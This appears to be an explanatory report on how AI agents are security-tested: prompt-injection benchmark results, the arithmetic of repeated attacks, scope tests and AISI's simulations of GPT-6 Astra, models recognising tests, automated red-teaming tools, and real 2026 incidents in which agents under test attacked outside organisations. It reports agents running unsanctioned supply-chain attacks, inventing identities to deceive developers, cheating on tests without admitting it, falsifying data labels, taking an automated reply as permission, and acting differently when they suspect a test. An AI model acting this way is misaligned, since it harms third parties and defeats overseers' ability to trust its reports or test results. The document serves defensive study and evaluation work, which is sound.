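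Their replacement, DecodingTrust-Agent, comes from the company Virtue AI and several US universities. It imitates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, in 14 fields of work. The imitations respond to the agent's actions, and testers can reset them so that every agent starts from the same point. Of the benchmark's 6,682 tasks, 2,806 contain no attack and measure how useful the agent is. In another 1,998, a third party has planted something to hijack an innocent user's request. In the remaining 1,878, the user asks the agent to do harm, sometimes with the help of planted material. The work took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours, which few organisations could spend on testing their own agents.

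An automated attacker wrote the attacks and tested them on a stand-in agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It had up to ten rounds to achieve each malicious goal and received feedback after every failure. The researchers selected from the attacks that worked and ran the same set against eight agents.

| Development kit or product | Model | Attack success, planted by a third party | Attack success, user is the attacker |
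|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |

The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent. That is true when the user is the attacker, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted planted instructions better. A company choosing on usefulness alone would have picked the Google agent, which completed the most harmless tasks (87.0 per cent) but was also the easiest to hijack with planted instructions.

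The harness alone can change a security score considerably. Planted attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 11 percentage points less often when it ran in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's kit. Scores also vary widely by field. Planted attacks on Claude Code succeeded in 7.1 per cent of finance tasks and 56.0 per cent of coding tasks, so its overall rate of 25.2 per cent is a poor estimate for either field.

Attacks also succeeded more often through tampered tools and tampered "skills" (stored instructions for a type of job) than through hostile text in emails or documents. The tester in the invoice example planted only an email, and so would have missed the routes where these agents were weakest.

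### Attackers who adapt

Before trying optimised attacks, Chen and colleagues gave agents the malicious goals as plain requests. Almost all of the agents refused, and the attack success rate was close to zero. With the optimised attacks, it rose to the levels in the table. A tester who had stopped after the plain requests would have recorded the results accurately and still reported that the agents were nearly perfect.

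A fixed set of attacks has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. All eight agents faced attacks made for a different agent, and no attacker adapted to their responses, so the table measures how well those attacks transfer. Someone who wanted to hijack Claude Code would test attacks on Claude Code itself, keep the ones that worked and change the ones that didn't, and could start from the published set. The table's figures are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often such an attacker would succeed.

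They also don't measure how often an agent is hijacked in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded attacks that failed against the stand-in, and most emails contain no attack. A fixed set works well for comparing agents, because every agent faces the same material.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative as models improve. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, OpenAI explains that it has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum. A near-perfect score may mean that models have become much harder to hijack, or only that they have become good at resisting those particular attacks.

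OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, so a model could learn to resist that attacker's methods without becoming more secure in general. One way to distinguish the two is to test with an attacker that was kept out of training. OpenAI took half the prompts from such an attacker in its fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. It also ran tests in which attackers from outside training read each answer and changed their approach over several turns. The model passed those tests only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test. Both kinds tested the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the product.

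### Repeated attempts

The every-attempt rule is much stricter than an average because small chances accumulate. Suppose each attempt to hijack an agent has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36, so the attacker has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 50 emails costs almost nothing, and if one success is enough to empty an account, 64 per cent is the figure that matters.

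OpenAI published figures for Astra both for single attacks and for repeated attempts. In OpenAI's own tests with planted instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, tested both models with 1,810 attacks from its own attack arena and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol.

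The attacks were different, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap comes from how successes were counted. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 0.21 per cent chance of success, would give the attacker about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Both results show a clear improvement from Sol to Astra, but the first makes the remaining risk look much smaller.

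The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal here. Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent is an average over many scenarios, and at least two situations could produce it. Every scenario might have the same small chance of failing on each attempt, in which case 150 attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Or 8.5 per cent of the scenarios might fail almost at once while the others never fail, in which case 150 attempts would do no better than 15. A company can't tell from the average which situation it faces, so it would need the results for each scenario. The remedies also differ, since a few weak scenarios can be fixed or blocked one by one.

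### What a clean record allows

An agent can pass every trial in a test and still fail a fair number of times in use. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without leaving its scope. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Higher failure rates would make the result even less likely. By the usual convention, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

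An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 similar tasks. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 300 trials without a failure can't rule out 1,000. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so showing that an agent fails in no more than one task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

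The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Each trial has the same chance of failure, and the result of one doesn't affect another.
- The tasks in the test are a fair sample of the tasks the agent will do.
- The model, harness, tools and permissions stay the same.
- The scorer notices every failure.

Testers often break the first assumption without meaning to. Three hundred trials might consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each. If the scenario largely decides the outcome, the repeat runs add almost no information, and the tester effectively has 30 observations. The limit then rises from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

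An adaptive attacker breaks both of the first two assumptions. He learns from each failure, so his attempts aren't repeats of one another, and he has no reason to draw his attacks from the tester's sample. Suppose an agent mishandles a rare form of invoice that turns up once in a million. The failure rate in ordinary work is tiny, and a test of three hundred random invoices will almost certainly miss the flaw. But an attacker who discovers it can send that form of invoice every time. The number of clean trials doesn't limit how often he succeeds, because his success rate depends on what he knows.

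A changed task has a similar effect even when nobody intends harm, since an agent tested 300 times on invoices has not been tested on contracts. The margin of error is often the smallest problem. With nearly 2,000 planted attacks, the margin on Claude Code's 25.2 per cent is only about 2 points either way. More attacks of the same kind would shrink that margin but would not reduce the other uncertainties.

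The arithmetic is most useful for accidental overreach, where a well-chosen sample of everyday tasks can say something about the next 100,000.

### Tests without an attacker

An agent could resist every planted instruction and still exceed its scope on its own, for example by renewing the signing subscription. Testers check for this by giving the agent an opportunity to do so in a test with no attacker.

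OpenAI ran tests of this sort in simulated email, messaging, sales and project-management applications. The instructions were ambiguous, some resources looked alike and the permissions were complicated, but every task had a safe way to finish. Without further guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8 per cent. OpenAI then gave both models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, as its products do by default. Sol's rate fell to 7.4 per cent and Astra's to 4.3 per cent. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of data disclosure, which stayed between 4 and 5 per cent. OpenAI designed these situations to cause trouble, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. They still matter to a company with an invoice agent, because even Astra with the policy made an unauthorised transaction in about one test in 23.

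Other tests put an obstacle in the agent's way, such as an "access denied" message, and record whether it looks for a way round. Sol did so in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent, mostly where little was at stake. In the hardest of these tests, OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier target outside the exercise, in the surrounding test system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that Astra's result doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

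Testers can't rely on an agent to say afterwards whether it broke the rules. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, reviewed its own cyber tests for cheating, which included any out-of-scope action taken as a shortcut to the goal. AISI found that every model it had examined for this attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

Scope tests are easy to confuse with capability tests, which measure what an agent can do when it has permission. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both took over a hardened imitation of a company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, an important Windows protection was disabled, and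 a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

A single success proves that a model can complete a task under the conditions tested, so a capability claim needs much less evidence than a security claim. But the AISI result doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would attack a network without permission, though it makes a mistake about that more serious.

### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

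AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this kind of restraint before the model's public release. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in several cyber evaluations, including one of AISI's own, had already attacked real organisations. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would do something similar in a setting where it could do no harm.

As OpenAI describes the set-up, the model receives a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The model can keep working on the exercise or use the connection to attack somebody else's software. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated every system and person the agent dealt with, so nothing it did reached the real world. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such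 activity, because it wanted to measure what the model would attempt without them.

The test measured how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews, though nobody had planted an instruction to do any of this.

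OpenAI's system card, first published more than three weeks before AISI's post, gives a lower rate of 12 per cent (60 cases in 499 runs) for runs where the exercise didn't mention the internet. The published figures should therefore not be combined into one rate. When AISI rewrote the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500.

A few words in the instructions reduced the behaviour about thirtyfold. That is good news for people who write instructions for agents, and it also supports the Five Eyes agencies' complaint that small changes in wording alter results. There were still 2 failures in 500, which, by the same reasoning as for a clean record, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3 per cent in that situation. That is high for an attack on outsiders that the instructions had ruled out.

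Astra often asked the simulated user for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even in runs where it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better than not asking, but the simulation had no enforced approval gate to block the action until a person answered.

OpenAI's test with the forbidden target and AISI's simulation ranked Sol and Astra in opposite order. Both gave the models a very hard hacking exercise and a tempting way around it. In OpenAI's test, Sol went out of scope in more than half the runs and Astra never did. In AISI's, Astra went out of scope over four times as often as Sol. The tests differ in what the model could attack and in how directly the exercise pointed to it, and either difference might explain the reversal. Neither test shows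 that one of these models generally stays in scope better than the other. OpenAI had AISI's early figures when it released Astra, so such results can inform a release decision but don't settle it.

AISI based its simulation on past incidents. This makes the scenario credible, but a test designed this way checks for failures that testers already know about. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers how to discover new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved technical question.

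### When the model recognises the test

Another limit, which AISI calls the most important for its results, is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, tests show only how it behaves when it has that suspicion.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it believes that nobody can get hurt. In the second case, AISI's 29.2 per cent would exaggerate the danger. AISI could not tell how much the suspicion influenced Astra. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is still dangerous if its belief is wrong. OpenAI's account of the tests reports that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers went out of scope after wrongly stating that parts of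 their environment were simulated.

Running more trials doesn't help if the agent can recognise a test. Suppose an agent exceeds its scope in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the tester will measure about 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, she will measure zero whether she runs 300 trials or 30,000, and her 95 per cent confidence won't apply to real tasks, because she has sampled only how the agent behaves when it knows it is being tested.

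In some tests, agents already often recognise that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1 per cent of samples across Apollo's tests, and 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days for the work.

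The signs of a test are hard to hide from an agent. In April 2026, AISI described putting an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform and trying to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

Testers can instead start from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one with simulated tools. A monitoring model then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of the Astra cases, the user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the agent extracted a service's secret token and used it to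 read Slack messages.

To check the realism, OpenAI had another model pick the real run from pairs containing one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, fairly close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

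The most obvious objection therefore doesn't undermine the comparison between the two models. The absolute rate, about 6 serious flags in 10,000 tasks, is less reliable because it depends on what the monitoring model noticed and on tasks from a single company's staff. OpenAI was also able to exclude only the runs in which a model wrote that it suspected a test. In its review of cheating, AISI found that models often broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning, and a model may also be able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

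## Which decisions in security testing need a person?

Software can now pick attacks, run them, score the results and draft the report. People still have to decide what a test should protect, which systems it may touch and which failures matter, because those decisions depend on knowledge of the organisation and on authority that testing software doesn't have. Scoring is the most contested step because software can score thousands of runs in the time a person needs for a few, but it makes mistakes that are hard for people to catch.

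### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants to test the agent more broadly than with one forged email. The company sets up a red-teaming campaign, in which testers attack the agent with the company's permission.

A person first has to decide what the campaign should protect. Dehghantanha lists four kinds of asset in an agent system: sensitive data, credentials, infrastructure and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. A program can read the agent's settings and list everything the agent can reach, but the settings don't show that leaking one file about a planned merger would hurt the company more than leaking ten thousand paid invoices.

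The company then chooses which attackers to assume. Dehghantanha's survey distinguishes outsiders with no special access, people who control content the agent reads, attackers who tamper with its components, insiders, and compromised outside services. A test campaign that leaves out insiders provides no evidence about attacks by them. A model could draft the list, but leaving out an attacker means accepting the risk, so the decision should be made by a person who will answer for any loss.

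A person has to decide which systems may be attacked, because only a system's owner can agree to an attack on it. Software can enforce the list of permitted addresses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), agents and human testers attacked a university's live network but were limited to 12 named subnets. Everything else was out of bounds, including the university's suppliers and cloud providers.

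Agents can now choose attacks, at least from a catalogue. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions that people and agents receive in red-teaming exercises. People can use their judgement to turn context into an attack, while agents need detailed methods but can work with any interface. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that manual testing remains critical for finding new kinds of attack. People are therefore most useful for identifying what the catalogue lacks. For example, a tester who learns that the accounts team approves anything marked "urgent" before a holiday without checking it might think of an attack that no catalogue contains.

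Running the tests is the easiest step to hand over to agents, because it is repetitive and every action leaves a record. Even so, Lin and colleagues had a person watch each agent throughout, with the power to end the session.

People need to decide what counts as a violation, including how to treat half-finished attacks. A program or a model can then apply that rule to score results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* identifies a risk in automated scoring that comes from its timing. People usually evaluate results after an exercise, whereas an agent's judge scores attacks during it, and those scores guide the next attack. If the judge wrongly records a success, a promising search may end too early. A person who corrects the score later can fix the report, but the rest of the search will not have been run.

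Severity depends on what the people rating it care about. In the university study, each finding earned between 1 and 8 points for its severity, plus points for technical complexity. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficult attacks, although conventional testing favours flaws that are easy to exploit. The professional with the most severe findings came fourth, because most of those flaws took little skill to exploit. A company worried about ordinary criminals might have ranked that tester first.

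Agents are poor judges of when to stop. OpenAI's Codex signalled that it was done in under 20 minutes, and the research agent CyAgent stopped just before two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. An agent may stop because it has run out of ideas, which is weak evidence that the target is secure. Testing often ends when the budget runs out, so a person has to decide whether the evidence gathered by then supports the claim the company wants to make.

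Software can also draft the report, but people decide who receives it and who has to fix what. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked four industry practitioners what they needed before acting on a finding. They wanted to know what the test had covered, how the testers had produced the finding, whether the same attack still worked after a fix, and whether the testing agents were up to date. A success rate alone doesn't provide this information. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, and that it can mislead if the attacks are unrelated to the system's job, such as asking a bank's chatbot about topics other than finance.

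### Dreadnode's testing agent

Dreadnode, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, has automated most of these steps in one product. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, who all work for Dreadnode, describe how it works in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026).

The operator types a goal in plain language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of rewording or encoding a request and 130 automatic scorers. It writes a script that combines its choices, runs the script against the target and collects the results. The operator can then ask for a different method without explaining the task again. The platform rates each finding for severity, labels it according to published frameworks such as OWASP's, and exports a report.

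In the paper's case study, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout model. It pursued 68 goals through 674 attacks and 7,727 trials in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. Dheekonda and colleagues say this cuts the work from weeks to hours.

The authors timed the three hours but did not measure the "weeks". Nobody ran the same assessment by hand, and the authors acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They also say that the case study was small and that, in the company's experience, a full assessment takes days. The saving is plausible, since assembling attack scripts by hand is slow. But a faster test is only better if it finds as much, and the paper has no evidence on what a human team would have found in the same model.

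The reported attack success rate of about 85 per cent is also hard to interpret. Of 674 attacks, the platform recorded 401 full jailbreaks (59.5 per cent), 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. Full and partial successes together make 62.5 per cent, more than 20 points below the reported rate. The authors don't explain the difference, but the platform also listed 573 "findings", which is 85 per cent of the attacks. Of those findings, 421 were of medium severity or above, exactly the number of full and partial successes. The other 152 were of low severity, so they seem to be answers that the platform had recorded as refusals.

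Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so a blind spot in the model could affect both. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can hallucinate, overstate severity and mistake partial compliance for a full jailbreak. Their platform lets a person reclassify any finding and record the reason, then recalculates the totals. The paper doesn't report how many of the 573 findings a person checked.

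The paper's section on human judgement argues that the agent changes where people apply their expertise but doesn't replace it. The operator decides what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk is acceptable, and no longer has to decide which function to call. This division is sensible, but the platform's defaults already determine part of what the operator is meant to decide. The platform sets severity from the type of goal and the judge's score, so a fully successful credential leak is rated critical whether the credential opens an empty test server or the payroll system, until a person changes the rating.

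The case study also tested only what a model would write, not what an agent would do with tools, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent would stay within its scope.

### People and agents on the same targets

Dheekonda and colleagues cite two earlier studies, both also from Dreadnode, rather than making a new comparison with human testers. One of them, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, the company's public platform of hacking puzzles. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5 per cent of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand.

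The study counts even a simple script that a person wrote as "automated", so it mostly compares people who used programs with people who didn't. Users also chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack script are probably better attackers to begin with. The researchers labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which tends to put persistent users in that group. Persistence matters on the platform, where fewer than 2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded but users eventually solved nearly half of the puzzles they took on. People working by hand were sometimes faster on puzzles that called for creative reasoning.

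#### AIRTBench

The other study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 language models directly on 70 Crucible puzzles, usually giving each model ten runs at each puzzle. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 puzzles at least once and succeeded in 46.9 per cent of its runs.

In AIRTBench, people and models each solved some puzzles that the other group mostly missed. Of the 444 people who tried one puzzle about extracting hidden information, 99 solved it, while no model did. Only 4 of 69 people solved another puzzle, but three models each solved it in one run out of ten. The platform accepts only a secret code that a solver gets by completing the attack, so neither people nor models could report a false success. This makes the scores trustworthy, but it also prevents AIRTBench from measuring false reports.

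Dawson and colleagues claim that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard puzzles. On the puzzle that three models solved, people took an average of 1,296.5 hours and Claude took 8.9 minutes. But 1,296.5 hours is 54 days around the clock. In their study of Crucible, Mulla and colleagues counted all the time between a user's first attempt and the successful one, including breaks. If AIRTBench did the same, much of the human time is nights, weekends and other work. The model times also appear to cover only successful runs, which leaves out the nine in which Claude failed. The models were certainly faster, but we don't know by how much. The solve rates are also out of date, because all the models are from early 2025 or before.

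#### ARTEMIS and the professionals

Lin and colleagues' study is a better guide to real work because it used a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten penetration testers, professionals who break into systems at the owner's request, competed with six existing agent set-ups and ARTEMIS, a new system in which one agent directs many others. The researchers ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models.

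| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Severity points | Total score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 95.2 | 2 |
| Professional with the most severe findings | 13 | 100% | 64 | 85.8 | 4 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 25.4 | 13 |

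The ten professionals found 49 different valid flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed. Eight of them gained control of a Windows machine through a remote-management web page. ARTEMIS struggled to operate the page, reported some minor misconfigurations there and moved on. It did better on an old server that modern browsers could not open because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up on the server, but both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and exploited it.

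The professionals and ARTEMIS differed most clearly in their false reports. Eight of the ten professionals submitted none, but 18 per cent of the findings from one version of ARTEMIS and 45 per cent from the other were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

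The study's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half its findings were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 and $59 figures cover only model usage fees, not the cost of the person who watched each session or the staff who checked the submissions.

Participants also had at most ten hours, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. With only ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS, the ranking could easily change if the test were repeated.

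#### Testers with AI assistance

More recent work studies people and agents working together. Park and colleagues had 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, attack a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with help from three agents. One agent suggested attacks, one flagged possible failures and one drafted reports. The students had the final say at each step, and only they decided how to continue a conversation.

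With assistance, the students' average attack success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But 35 of the 71 had no success with or without assistance, and six said the suggestions had led them to imitate the agent's style.

The results on judgement are more worrying. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the study counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is large. The students entered the same type of failure as the detector in 264 of those 275 cases, and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One wrote that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The right to overrule the agent made little difference for these students because they seldom used it, though professionals might be harder to sway.

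According to Srivastava and colleagues' summary, Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) concludes that automation increases coverage, human oversight remains indispensable, and red teaming is fundamentally different from benchmarking. A benchmark puts the same questions to every system, while a red team has to work out how a particular system could go wrong, which requires knowing how people use it. These lessons come from the Microsoft red team's wide experience, not from a controlled comparison. They also aren't independent of Dreadnode's position, since Dheekonda is an author of both papers.

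### When a machine scores the test

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test runs and exceeds its scope in 100 of them. An automated judge catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about nearly 98 per cent of the runs, but fewer than a third of its flags are correct. Clean runs outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so its small error rate on clean runs produces more false alarms than there are violations. If half the runs had been violations, the same judge would have raised 4,600 flags, and 4,500 of them would have been correct. A judge that scores very well on a set of successful attacks can therefore raise mostly false alarms on ordinary work.

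People can identify the false alarms by reviewing all 288 flags. The ten missed violations are much harder to find because nothing distinguishes them from the 9,702 clean runs. If reviewers check 500 unflagged runs at random, they will find about half a violation on average, and there is a 59 per cent chance that they will find none. Finding none would still be compatible with up to about 58 missed violations, by the rule of dividing three by the number of clean trials, so the reviewers couldn't tell this judge from a far worse one.

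The same arithmetic weakens proposals that people check a random 10 or 20 per cent of runs. A 10 per cent sample means 1,000 reviews and would contain about ten of the 100 violations, only one of which the judge had missed. A 20 per cent sample doubles both the reviews and the violations found. If people instead used 1,000 reviews to check all 288 flagged runs and 712 unflagged ones, they would expect to confirm about 91 violations. A percentage is also a poor way to set sample size, because 10 per cent of 200 runs is only 20, too few to learn anything about rare failures.

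A random sample is still useful for estimating how often a judge raises false alarms, since those are common enough to show up. Testers can look for misses more effectively by planting violations and counting how many the judge catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true rate on violations like those is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. This method works only for violations the testers thought of. They can also review every run in which a miss would do serious harm, such as any run in which money moved, whether or not the judge flagged it.

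All these figures hold only if the reviewer is always right. In Park and colleagues' study, students disagreed with the type of failure the detector assigned in only 4 per cent of flagged exchanges. The detector may often have been correct, so this isn't an error rate. But a reviewer who rejected just 4 per cent of the 198 false alarms would leave 190 of them in the report. One easy precaution is to hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own.

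### Can people direct tests they no longer run?

Dheekonda and colleagues argue that operators now spend more time assembling attacks than thinking about the target, and that nobody should have to memorise the settings of 45 methods. If they are right, a tester who stops writing scripts loses little of value and has more time to plan.

The university study has some of the best evidence for this view. Lin and colleagues took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found each flaw with at least one of the hints. They concluded that ARTEMIS was weak at recognising where to look but could generally carry out an attack once it had the right target. That suggests a person and an agent could work together efficiently if the person identified where to look and the agent carried out the attack.

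However, the researchers knew where to point only because human testers had already found the flaws by working on the network. The main worry about handing over execution is that directing a test takes a sense of what is missing and which results look wrong, and testers may get that sense from running tests. Lin and colleagues observed that the weaker professionals relied too heavily on automated tools without validating the output, while the best combined scanning with careful manual analysis. A manager who has only read summaries might pass on ARTEMIS's report of a successful login that someone who has watched many logins fail would probably question.

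None of these studies followed testers for months, so they can't show whether skill fades. Park and colleagues found disengagement within a single session, which isn't the same as losing skill. One of their results suggests that AI assistance may improve skill, although the study wasn't designed to isolate learning. Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time when the assistance was available and 4.4 per cent when it wasn't, and some students said that the examples had taught them how to attack. Assistance may also help beginners while making experts less skilled.

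An organisation can guard against the loss by letting agents run most of a campaign and having people test one part by hand before they see the agents' results. This keeps the testers in practice and gives a rough measure of what the agents miss. If people find ten flaws and the agents found only six of them, the agents are probably missing a substantial share of what a person can find. A sample of the agents' runs, however large, could not reveal this because it contains only the attacks the agents tried.

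## How can agents be tested without the tests causing harm?

To find out the most an agent can do, testers have to remove its usual restrictions. If a product's classifiers stay on during a hacking test, a low score may show only that the classifiers work, and the developer still won't know how strong they need to be. An agent without internet access also lacks tools that a human attacker would have. But an agent with hacking skills, internet access and no safeguards can attack people who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026, this happened in tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI.

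Making simulations more realistic also creates a danger, because agents then find it harder to tell when they have strayed onto a real system. Testers try to make simulations convincing so that models won't recognise them as tests. Anthropic points out that hacking exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence to a model that the target is real.

The tests were all capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a purpose-built system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. They went wrong because of quite different human decisions.

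### Anthropic and its testing partner

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

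The exercises came from Irregular, a start-up that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the open connection until the review. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag, so an agent that came across a real company had not been told to keep out.

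The agents mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, though one published malicious software that 15 real systems then ran. In the incident with the most serious impact, Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real website. In four runs, agents attacked the real company, and they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Anthropic acted quickly once its review began. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day and began notifying the affected organisations three days later. But the earliest attack had happened in April, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

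Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review also missed an incident. In August, staff collecting records for an outside investigation found overlooked transcripts of a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but the second stage still depended on a model's ability to recognise a serious incident.

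### AISI's open connection

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In July, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions. Nine of those runs and 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other run involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused.

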